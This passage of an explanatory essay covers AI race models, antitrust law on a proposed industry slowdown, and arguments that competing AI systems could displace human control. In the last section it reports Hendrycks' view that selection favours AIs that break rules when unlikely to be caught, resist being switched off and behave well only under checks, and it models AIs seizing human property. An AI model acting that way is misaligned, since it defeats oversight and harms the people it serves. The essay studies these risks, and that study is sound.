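Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the winner still takes everything. But after the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. One company's pause did not end the race, but it is a stronger reaction than Tan predicts.

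### The prize and the shared risk

Developers in these models have reason to hurry because they want to win the prize and because they bear only part of the risk that their speed creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two motives.

In Gan's model, three developers start with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The hazard rate is the monthly chance of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. It rises with the models' capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36%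 of what it would have been. Slowing down therefore gives developers more safety knowledge at each level, but exposes them to the hazard at that level for longer.

Gan calls the total hazard that one more month of delay removes "the value of a month". A developer keeps delaying as long as this value is above a hurdle. If all developers had to follow one rule that maximised their joint profit, the hurdle would be only the cost of waiting a month for their money, which Gan sets at *r* = 0.25%.

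A developer racing against *N* − 1 others has a higher hurdle, for two reasons. It counts only 1/*N* of the hazard that its own research adds, so delay has to remove *N* times as much hazard to be worth the wait. It would also lose ground in the contest. The strength of this effect depends on π, the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, and on κ, which measures how much a head start helps. The hurdle becomes

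*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With three developers, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The hurdle is then about 8.3% a month (0.75% + 7.5%), 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
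| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that chose them using its own judgment. He then set κ so that racing developers would spend 50% of their computing power on capability. The remaining rows follow from the equations and those numbers. None of them is an estimate of what real companies would do or of how dangerous AI is. The common rule's 0.06% is also close to a complete halt in capability research, and the milder rule with a 12-month limit leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

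A lower starting risk makes the gap much smaller. If the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. Gan notes that AI researchers in surveys typically put the risk from AI at 5 to 10%, though they were not asked about a race at full speed. At a starting risk of about 11.8%, the value of a month falls to 0.75%. Below that level, impatience and the risk passed on to others are enough, without a contest, to make developers in the model spend half their computing power on capability.

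The share of the added risk attributed to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If each developer must first count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33% with the contest still running, and the contest then accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the starting risk is 25%. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger strengthen each other, since a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates is freer to chase the prize.

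The chance of catastrophe also depends on the number of developers. It is 53% with two developers instead of three, and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that an extra developer adds no hazard at a given speed. If every developer adds its own hazard, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Developers respond to lower risk by going faster, which offsets some of the benefit of better safety research. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every developer used for safety from 5% to 25%, the racing developers put all the rest into capability, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 53.6%. It was 4.1% for developers that used the same share for safety and also followed a common rule on speed.

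### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

Gan finds that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published all its capability findings. No developer could then get ahead, so there would be no race. Each developer's research would also advance all of them equally, so each would have to take into account all the danger it added.

Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, however, publication that made all teams equally capable would reduce the leader's margin to zero, and its safety too. The results differ because a team in *Racing to the Precipice* can still win a level race by taking fewer precautions, while in Gan's ideal case extra speed can't win anything. Real publication would probably fall between the two. Gan points out that companies publish late and keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

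Slowing down alone achieves much less than a limit on all three developers. If one gives up almost all its progress by cutting its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from the same limit on all three.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Gan finds that rivals' response to a small step toward caution depends on how large the prize is compared with what every developer keeps regardless of who wins. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times that amount and speed up if it is less. Whether such commitments can last depends on monitoring and penalties as well as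 on rivals' first reactions.

### A large prize, and safety that costs speed

All these models assume that the winner gets much more than the others. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if the second team's dislike of losing were 0.2 instead of 0.5, a leader with the same margin of 0.2 could choose full safety. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of the total, with everything else unchanged, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Tan assumes the most unequal outcome, in which whoever comes second gets almost nothing. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much a developer really gains by being first, which none of the models measures.

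Firms could also choose to make the prize smaller. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", a promise by AI developers to give much of any extremely large profit to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and every firm values money given to those causes 80% as much as profit of its own. With the earlier lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Both firms expect to do better than in the original race, so both have a reason to sign. But a company that has won such a prize may be powerful enough to break its promise.

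The assumption that safety slows developers down fits some precautions better than others. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so competition may lead a developer to do it sooner. Testing a finished model for months before release takes time, as does keeping agents under tighter control during training, and customers see little of that work. In the race models, the precautions that matter most are those that slow a developer down.

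The models also leave out most of what customers do. In Gan's model, developers serve customers, but gaining or losing revenue doesn't affect their decisions. The models therefore can't refute the claim that lost sales keep firms careful. They show what happens when that pressure is weak compared with the reward for speed.

Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in a practice after a few people had mentioned it. He gives no figures, and he accepts that this "race to the top" works best for a company in the lead, whose progress also speeds up everyone else. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that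 Anthropic is pushing its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so he doesn't consider the safety improvements worth the race to superintelligence.

Slowing down helps only if people use the time to learn about safety. When Gan removes safety learning from his model, delay only prolongs exposure to danger, and even a rule that applied to every developer would not slow them down. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of more capable ones. He believes researchers can learn this from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

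If the models are right about the effect of more competitors, merging AI companies would make the technology safer. But none of the models includes what buyers would pay after a merger, or what a company with no serious rival might do with its power.

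## The case that the danger is too little competition

People who hold this position fear that a few companies will control the leading AI models and use that control against customers, smaller rivals and eventually the public. They see an agreement among those companies to slow down as a step towards that outcome, even if the companies sincerely believe AI is dangerous.

### What buyers lose

In 1838, Augustin Cournot published a model that economists still use for markets with few sellers. Each firm decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given, and the price adjusts until buyers purchase the total. Suppose a unit of AI service costs 20 to supply and buyers want 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*. With *n* equal firms, total sales are then 80*n*/(*n* + 1).

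| Number of firms | Price | Units sold | Buyers' gain | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 1,422 | 1,422 |
| 4 | 36 | 64 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Very many | 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 |

When a firm sells one more unit, it lowers the price of every unit in the market. A monopolist bears all of that loss, while one of four equal firms bears only a quarter of it and so sells more freely. If the four firms agreed to sell 10 units each, they would reproduce the monopoly outcome. Their joint profit would rise by 576, and buyers would lose 1,248. The difference of 672 is a net loss, because buyers would no longer get 24 units that they valued at more than the cost of production.

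The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist also has less to gain from a better product, because the new product replaces one that already makes money. If the monopolist in the table could earn 2,000 instead of 1,600 with a better model, it would gain only 400, so it would not spend 500 to develop it. A newcomer that could take over the whole market would gain 2,000. The monopolist may still pay for the better model if it expects a newcomer to build one, so the effect is strongest when something keeps newcomers out.

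Supporters of a slowdown want firms to have less incentive to build more capable models. But a firm that doesn't fear losing customers also has less reason to fix the faults customers notice, and rivals can agree to limit safety measures as well as strengthen them. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust fumes more than the law required.

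Firms that own parts of each other compete less hard even without an agreement. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* (2026). If Microsoft's own AI products take a customer worth $10 in profit away from OpenAI, Microsoft loses $2.70 as a shareholder, so it gains only $7.30 overall.

### Suspicion from left and right

Cory Doctorow, a writer and critic of large technology companies, argues in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* (2026) that AI companies are afraid of competition rather than their products. He says customers can easily switch chatbots. After one major update to Anthropic's Claude, many of OpenAI's best customers switched to it almost overnight. Makers of AI gadgets told him they could change suppliers "with the click of a mouse". Each company therefore has to pay for a better model before the last one has earned back its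 cost.

A pact not to compete would end this, but antitrust law forbids one. Even with a pact, customers could switch to Chinese open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers and which Doctorow says are only four months behind. He thinks warnings about superintelligence could persuade the government to permit the pact and ban the Chinese models.

Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, cites earlier collusion, including a secret agreement among big technology companies not to recruit each other's engineers, as evidence of motive. That history is a reason to distrust the industry, but it doesn't show that the present warnings are false. Doctorow regards superintelligence as hype, but if the danger is real, a slowdown could benefit both the companies and the public.

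His account also implies that AI companies have little market power today, because a firm can't charge much more than its rivals if its customers can switch quickly. The monopoly he fears would need the government's help, since a private agreement among companies couldn't stop customers from moving to open models.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, is similarly suspicious from the political right. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his reply to Amodei and Altman. Sacks calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and tells them to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models are that frightening. He accuses them of wanting antitrust law suspended so they can form a cartel. He thinks customers and the threat of lawsuits already give them good business reasons to make their models more predictable.

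Sacks thinks the two companies can slow down without falling behind because nobody else is at the frontier. But each could still fall behind the other. In the post that Townhall quotes, he also advises them to agree not to build superintelligence, which, taken literally, is the kind of deal he accuses them of seeking.

The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had already argued in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that regulation threatens small companies, and called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups. They invest in such start-ups, so they too have a stake in the answer. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, finds their concern for "little tech" hollow because Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years.

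### Safety rules that keep rivals out

A safety rule that applies to every company can still favour large ones. An audit that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* warns that such burdens would kill new companies, and suggests that open-source models may be the biggest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. A rule that required developers to monitor how people use their models would be especially hard for developers of open models to follow, because they can't see what happens on customers' own computers.

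Lawmakers can spare small firms by exempting models below a certain capability. Amodei proposes regulating US frontier companies, which would exempt most start-ups until they caught up. Established companies would most want protection from start-ups at that point, but the start-ups' models would also be about as dangerous as other frontier models.

Companies that write safety standards together can gain an advantage before any law exists. *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set the threshold for releasing a model influences when its rivals can release theirs. The article also describes Project Glasswing, a group Anthropic formed to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members get exclusive access to a powerful Anthropic model called Mythos Preview. Limiting access keeps the model away from attackers, but it also gives members a tool their competitors can't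 buy.

The choice of inspector also matters. The American Conservative notes that Open Philanthropy helps fund METR, an evaluator that Amodei favours. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. These ties would give a rival of Anthropic reason to object if METR alone could delay the rival's models, though they don't show that METR has treated anyone unfairly.

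### Private control as political power

An ordinary monopolist can overcharge its customers. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that a company that controlled much of the world's supply of machine intelligence could also cut off a firm it disliked, or bring a country to a standstill as a national strike would.

In Carvalho's scenario, governments competing with each other and desperate for growth give AI companies lighter rules than other businesses. The AI companies use this advantage to absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics. Because AI also matters for national security, the companies become partners of the state, and control of the economy passes to very few people. Once machines can replace workers and soldiers, those people no longer depend on the rest of the population and have less reason to preserve public education or democracy. Carvalho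 therefore thinks it matters not only whether anyone controls AI, but also who controls the people who do.

He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. It begins with competition between countries, so rivalry at one level can produce monopoly at another. He also acknowledges that concentration depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leading models. A company can't extort a country if there is a cheap substitute only four months behind its own model. Carvalho sees competition policy as critical to preventing such power from building up.

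### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. The law firm Holland & Knight describes the two tests courts use to identify them.

Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal per se, which means that a court condemns them without asking about their effects or the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefit.

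The legal test a court applies could decide a case about pacing. Holland & Knight thinks a court could treat a joint promise to slow capability development as a limit on output. A promise to jointly fund safety research, while each company sets its own timetable, would look very different. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed common safety procedures and treated later releases as a side effect.

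David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thinks the law already protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. For instance, two developers testing a model together might agree not to release it until the tests end. A general limit on computing power would be harder to tie to such a project.

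*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a serious obstacle to using safety to defend an agreement among AI firms to slow down. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would lead engineers to do cheap work that endangered the public. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that claim. It held that the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition improves safety and quality as well as price, so rivals can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An industry that wants an exception has to ask Congress.

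Rivals can still defend a safety standard that makes competition work better, for example by giving buyers a common test for comparing models. That defence is weakest when the people in danger aren't buyers. In the earlier example of North and South, an agreement to stop cutting safety tests produces a net gain, but buyers lose while the firms and outsiders gain. The outsiders' gain isn't a benefit to competition, so it doesn't help this defence, and the agreement looks like a cartel that enriches the firms at buyers' expense.

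The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies only partial protection from antitrust law. It guarantees that courts will judge genuine joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Partners that notify the government of their venture also owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust lawsuit, instead of the usual triple damages. However, the act doesn't cover restrictions on the partners' other research unless those restrictions are necessary to protect confidential information. A joint safety laboratory could qualify, but a promise by each company to slow its own capability research probably would not.

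### The class action of September 2026

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs claim the companies agreed to slow down, which reduces the value of a subscription. The plaintiffs say the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him.

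The plaintiffs' argument closely follows the *Professional Engineers* decision. They say the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't deny that AI is dangerous. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they don't object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

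The plaintiffs may struggle to prove there was an agreement. Executives can endorse an essay without promising each other to do what it proposes. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Musk's reply as "Dario is right", which doesn't specify a limit on pace or a date. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the complaint also cites the July statement on pacing. But employees signed that statement, and it asked for government action. US law generally protects companies that lobby together, even for rules that would hurt their competitors.

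Without direct evidence of an agreement, plaintiffs have to show that rivals acted in parallel and that other facts point to collusion. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Dismisses Price-Fixing Claims* (2026) describes a case in which buyers of concrete additives failed to do this. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) reports that cardboard buyers got past the motion to dismiss. They alleged that manufacturers had raised prices in at least seven closely timed rounds, with public announcements shortly before. The AI subscribers sued six days after the alleged agreement, too soon to show a similar pattern. OpenAI also paused training before Amodei's essay came out, and it had its own reason to pause after the attack on Hugging Face.

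Even if there was an agreement, the subscribers must show that it harmed them. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin recently dismissed a claim that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that they would otherwise have had a better search engine. The AI subscribers would similarly need evidence that they would have had better models without the alleged agreement. Legal 500's review of 8 November reported the filing of the suit but no ruling.

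### An exemption or clearer guidance

Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The case for a waiver doesn't depend on the lawsuit succeeding, because a company that risks paying triple damages may avoid even a harmless conversation about safety. Under *Professional Engineers*, an industry that wants an exception should ask Congress for it, and lawmakers sometimes agree. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 77 to 22 in late September for an antitrust exemption for college sports.

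Proposals to exempt AI companies from antitrust law have met opposition. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give the most powerful companies in history an exemption, because they could use it to collude. Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting work on safety. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked opposed an exemption. One said industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another feared that new technology would soon make a law written by Congress obsolete.

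The effect of a waiver would depend on what it covered. Letting companies share test results or describe dangerous incidents would give them little opportunity to raise prices, but it wouldn't directly slow development. Amodei's plan could extend to limits on computing power and on using AI to improve AI, which would slow development more but would also be more useful to a cartel.

Many of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies, but the agencies had little to offer. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission took comments on a replacement from February to May 2026, but had not issued one when *The “Safety” Cartel* appeared.

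The old guidelines would not have protected a general slowdown anyway. Their safe zone for joint research required at least three independent research efforts outside the collaboration, and an agreement among all frontier developers would leave none. The International Center for Law and Economics has proposed protecting research collaborations with up to 25% of the market, a limit that would also exclude such an agreement.

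Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. Several of the Chamber's experts liked this option because it would let officials judge a specific proposal. But a letter doesn't stop customers from suing. The Antitrust Division also had no permanent head. Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July, but the full Senate had not voted on him by 24 November, the date of Skadden's review.

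### Would a single winner be safer?

People who fear an AI race can accept everything above about prices and still prefer fewer developers, because disaster is less likely in several race models when fewer firms compete. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% with three developers and 53% with two.

Whether it is better to have two developers than three depends on what the remaining two would do with their power. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 75% with three developers and 53% with two, that an abuse of power would be as bad as a catastrophe, and that three developers would keep each other from committing one. The chance of a good outcome is then 25% with three developers and 47% × (1 − *b*) with two, where *b* is the chance that the two abuse their power if no catastrophe happens. Two developers are better unless *b* is above about 47%. If the chance of catastrophe were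 only 10% with three developers and 6% with two, three would be better if *b* were above about 4%. People who disagree about mergers may therefore agree about the dangers of monopoly and differ only about how dangerous the race is.

Consolidation might not reduce the pressure to race either. In Gan's formula, the race adds κ(*N* − 1)π to the threshold that a month of delay has to meet. This term is 7.5% with three developers and 3.75% with two. But if the winner of the last round could expect no rivals afterwards, the prize might grow from half of what the developers stand to gain to all of it, which would bring the term back to 7.5%. Developers in other countries would also keep racing.

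A single winner would also be harder to correct. Its customers couldn't leave, and employees who objected to its practices would have no comparable company to join. Outsiders would have no rival model to compare with its own when judging its safety. In Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, Altman describes a "narrow middle path" between losing control to AI and letting one company, person or country gain too much power.

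Government safety rules could slow every developer without letting them agree on prices or merge. One of the Chamber's experts prefers such rules to any exemption, and the subscribers suing the AI companies don't object to such rules. But the rules would need to be simple enough for new companies to follow, or they would create the monopoly this side of the debate wants to prevent.

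## The case that competing AI systems will displace human control

A company can test its AI systems carefully, obey every safety rule and please its customers, and still contribute to a result that nobody wants. Suppose companies grow faster if they let AI make more of their decisions. Each step may lower prices for customers, and no accident has to happen. Yet after enough years, companies that keep people in charge will do only a small part of the world's business. Breaking up the largest AI companies wouldn't prevent this, and stronger competition could make it happen sooner.

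### How a practice spreads without anyone wanting it to

Imagine that companies run mostly by AI do a tenth of all business and grow by 20% a year, while companies run by people grow by 10%. The ratio of AI-run to human-run business starts at 1 to 9 and rises by a factor of 1.2/1.1 every year. The two are equal after

ln 9 / ln(1.2/1.1) ≈ 25 years.

Another 25 years later, AI-run companies do nine tenths of the business. No company in this example changes its methods, and the human-run companies grow too, reaching almost 11 times their original size in the first 25 years.

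The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others (differential fitness). Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI will meet all three. Customers adapt models to different tasks, developers build new models by copying and changing old ones, and the more useful models spread faster.

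He justifies the conditions with the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes over time. In the example, it gives the yearly change in the AI-run share of business, *p*:

Δ*p* = [*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *h*) + *T*] / *g*

Here *a* and *h* are the yearly growth factors of AI-run and human-run companies (1.2 and 1.1), *g* is the average growth factor, and *T* is the business that switches to AI management during the year, net of any that switches back. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) measures variation and is zero if all companies are alike, and *a* − *h* is the growth advantage of AI-run companies. If no company switches, *T* is zero, and *p* rises by 0.009/1.11, or 0.8 percentage points, in the first year. When AI-run companies do half of all business, their share rises by 2.2 points a year.

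The process could stop if some AI-run business went back to human management. If 7.5% of it did so each year, *T* would start at −0.009 and the share would stay at a tenth.

How quickly AI-run companies would displace human-run ones depends on how much faster they grow. If AI-run companies grew by 12% a year instead of 20%, they would need about 122 years to reach half of all business. If they grew by 50%, they would need seven years. These figures also assume a constant growth gap, which is a strong assumption because human-run companies would copy whatever worked. Copying would narrow the gap but also spread AI management faster. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption.

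Economists have long reasoned about companies in this way. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Someone who knew which road it was could predict where there would still be traffic later, without knowing the drivers' reasons. Similarly, profitable companies outlast those that lose money, whether their managers planned well or were lucky. If handing decisions to AI is profitable, the practice spreads whether managers adopt it because it is fashionable or do so reluctantly.

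The economist Sidney Winter objected that companies can't preserve or copy a successful practice if nobody knows what made it succeed, and that weak competition eliminates few of the unsuccessful ones. His point about copying applies less to AI, because a company can often buy the same model its rival uses, whereas it has to guess how a rival's management style works.

### What could go wrong with the AI systems, the companies and the state

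Hendrycks expects the most successful AI systems to be "selfish", meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at other people's expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will generally earn more. An AI that a company can easily switch off is also likely to disappear sooner than one the company has come to depend on. A developer can't solve the problem by building a considerate AI, because its customers will switch to other developers' less considerate ones.

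How much an AI gains from breaking rules depends on enforcement. If breaking a rule earns 10, the fine is 50 and the chance of getting caught is 10%, the AI gains 5 on average. It loses if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. Hendrycks accepts that regulation can change which AIs succeed, and he proposes groups of cooperative AIs that restrain the others. But he fears that capable AIs would learn to behave well only when somebody is checking, much as Volkswagen's cars limited their emissions properly only during tests.

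As evidence that competition already erodes safety, Hendrycks cites developers' move from programs with rules people could read, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that performed better but were harder to understand. This supports his claim that developers will sacrifice transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that the AIs they choose will act against their users. Hendrycks himself calls his story of how that could happen speculative. Researchers have begun to test whether competition makes AI agents less honest.

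In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), the danger comes from how companies interact. Critch imagines software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads until it has replaced most managers. Automated mining, construction and manufacturing companies then trade mainly with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from human-run companies. The web sells people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that it has harmed consumers. Later, when it no longer needs to please people, it uses up farmland, water and other things that people need and machines don't.

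Critch tells the story several ways, with AI replacing managers first in one version and engineers first in another. Some banks fall behind, while others automate themselves to keep up. Every version ends the same way because the pressure to produce faster remains. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant: the group will get there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Fixing or shutting down one AI system may therefore achieve little. Critch would also reduce the competitive pressure and give companies better ways to cooperate.

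AI managers might fail to prevent this even if they did what their owners wanted, and owners want dividends and clean water. A board might tell its AI chief executive to stop waiting for approval because the delay was losing contracts to faster rivals. The board would then lose some control even though the AI was following its instructions. Every board might prefer that all of them slowed down, but any board that did so alone would risk losing contracts, the same problem North and South faced when they cut their safety tests.

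Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry more about what happens when institutions stop needing people. They point out that US consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and that labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did all this work, people would still have votes and some money, but they would lose the influence that comes from being needed.

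Culture could change in the same way. Ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them have tended to die out with those communities. Once AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to each other, ideas could spread whether or not they help people survive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, agrees that this limit would no longer apply.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people are richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford food and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and electricity. Neither case requires AI systems to seek power or disobey. Training AI systems to be honest and unselfish would therefore address most of Hendrycks' worry but leave much of the risk that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

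### Why economists often reach the opposite conclusion

Alchian's argument usually makes economists more confident in markets. A company profits by selling something for more than it costs to produce, and customers won't pay that much unless they want it. So the companies that survive are the ones that give customers what they want, even if their managers are selfish or ignorant. If an AI-run company cheats its customers or ignores their instructions, it should lose them to another AI-run company.

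One of Hendrycks' own examples, the history of web browsers, fits this reading. He describes it as a case of evolution outside biology. Microsoft tried to protect Internet Explorer by making it hard to remove and requiring it for some websites, but users found it slow and insecure, and they left. Selection among browsers was fierce, but people did the selecting, and Chrome spread because they preferred it.

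Economists also ask who receives the income. The profits of an AI-run company still belong to its shareholders. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40. AI then raises output to 500 but cuts the workers' share to 5%, so workers earn 25 and owners 475. People as a whole earn five times as much. Those who lived only on wages are worse off, but a tax of about 7.4% on the owners' income would be enough to bring workers back to 60. In this example, AI causes a large distribution problem, but people don't lose control of the economy.

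Both replies assume that people remain the customers and the owners. Kulveit and colleagues question exactly that assumption.

### Law between people and machines

The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, thinks people should worry less about what AI systems want and more about whether they obey the same law as everybody else, because what robots want doesn't matter much if they get it mostly by trading. He compares humanity in a world of far more capable robots to a pensioner choosing a country to retire to, who has few skills to offer and mainly needs neighbours who respect property rights. Hanson thinks people could live well on their savings for a long time if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people.

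Several writers have since tried to explain why powerful AI systems would obey such a law. Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, argue that today's law will probably trap people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best move is to destroy or permanently disempower the other. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can, so that both sides have more to gain from peace.

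Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, adds that an AI with wages and savings would risk losing them in a revolt. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips. On the podcast AXRP (2026), he also argued that AIs wouldn't rob people, because robbery would undermine a property system that was extremely valuable to them, and each AI might fear being robbed next.

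If AIs fear that seizing human wealth could collapse the property system, people are safer when they own a smaller share, other things being equal. Suppose AIs own 95% of all wealth and people own 5%. If the AIs seize the 5%, there is a chance *q* that the system collapses and they lose everything. Their expected share is then 100 × (1 − *q*)%, compared with 95% if they leave people alone, so they gain on average only if *q* is below 5%. If people owned half of all wealth, the AIs would gain on average whenever *q* was below 50%.

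But *q* might be very small. Governments have often taken the property of one group while protecting everybody else's, and AIs could agree on a rule that allowed them to take property only from humans. Such a rule would be hardest to write if there were no clear line between people and machines, or if some AIs were becoming obsolete themselves and feared the same treatment. AIs with enough political influence could also change the law so that they could take people's property legally.

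Even perfect respect for property might not protect a pensioner from rising prices. If people's income grows by 5% a year while the price of land and energy grows by 8%, after 25 years their income will buy only about half as much of both. Owning land would protect people from this, but those without property would need help from the state. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies to Hanson that machines that wanted people to be happy would do far more for them than machines that only traded with them. Hanson's approach is therefore most attractive to people who doubt that anyone can reliably give AI such values.

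### When buyers, owners and voters stop steering

Buyers influence what companies make more than how companies make decisions. A traveler chooses the cheaper airline ticket because it makes little difference to her trip whether people or AI systems set the airline's strategy. If AI management lowers costs, her choice helps it spread. She may dislike living in an economy that people no longer run, but her one ticket barely affects that. Competition for customers therefore doesn't protect human control, though it does protect people from AI-run companies that serve them badly.

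Buyers would lose even their power over products if people's spending became a small part of demand. Today, a mine that sells to a steelworks still depends on somebody eventually buying a car. The companies in Critch's production web don't depend on such purchases, because they produce in order to produce more. But they have to reinvest their profits instead of paying them out, so whether buyers lose their power depends on whether owners can withdraw the profits.

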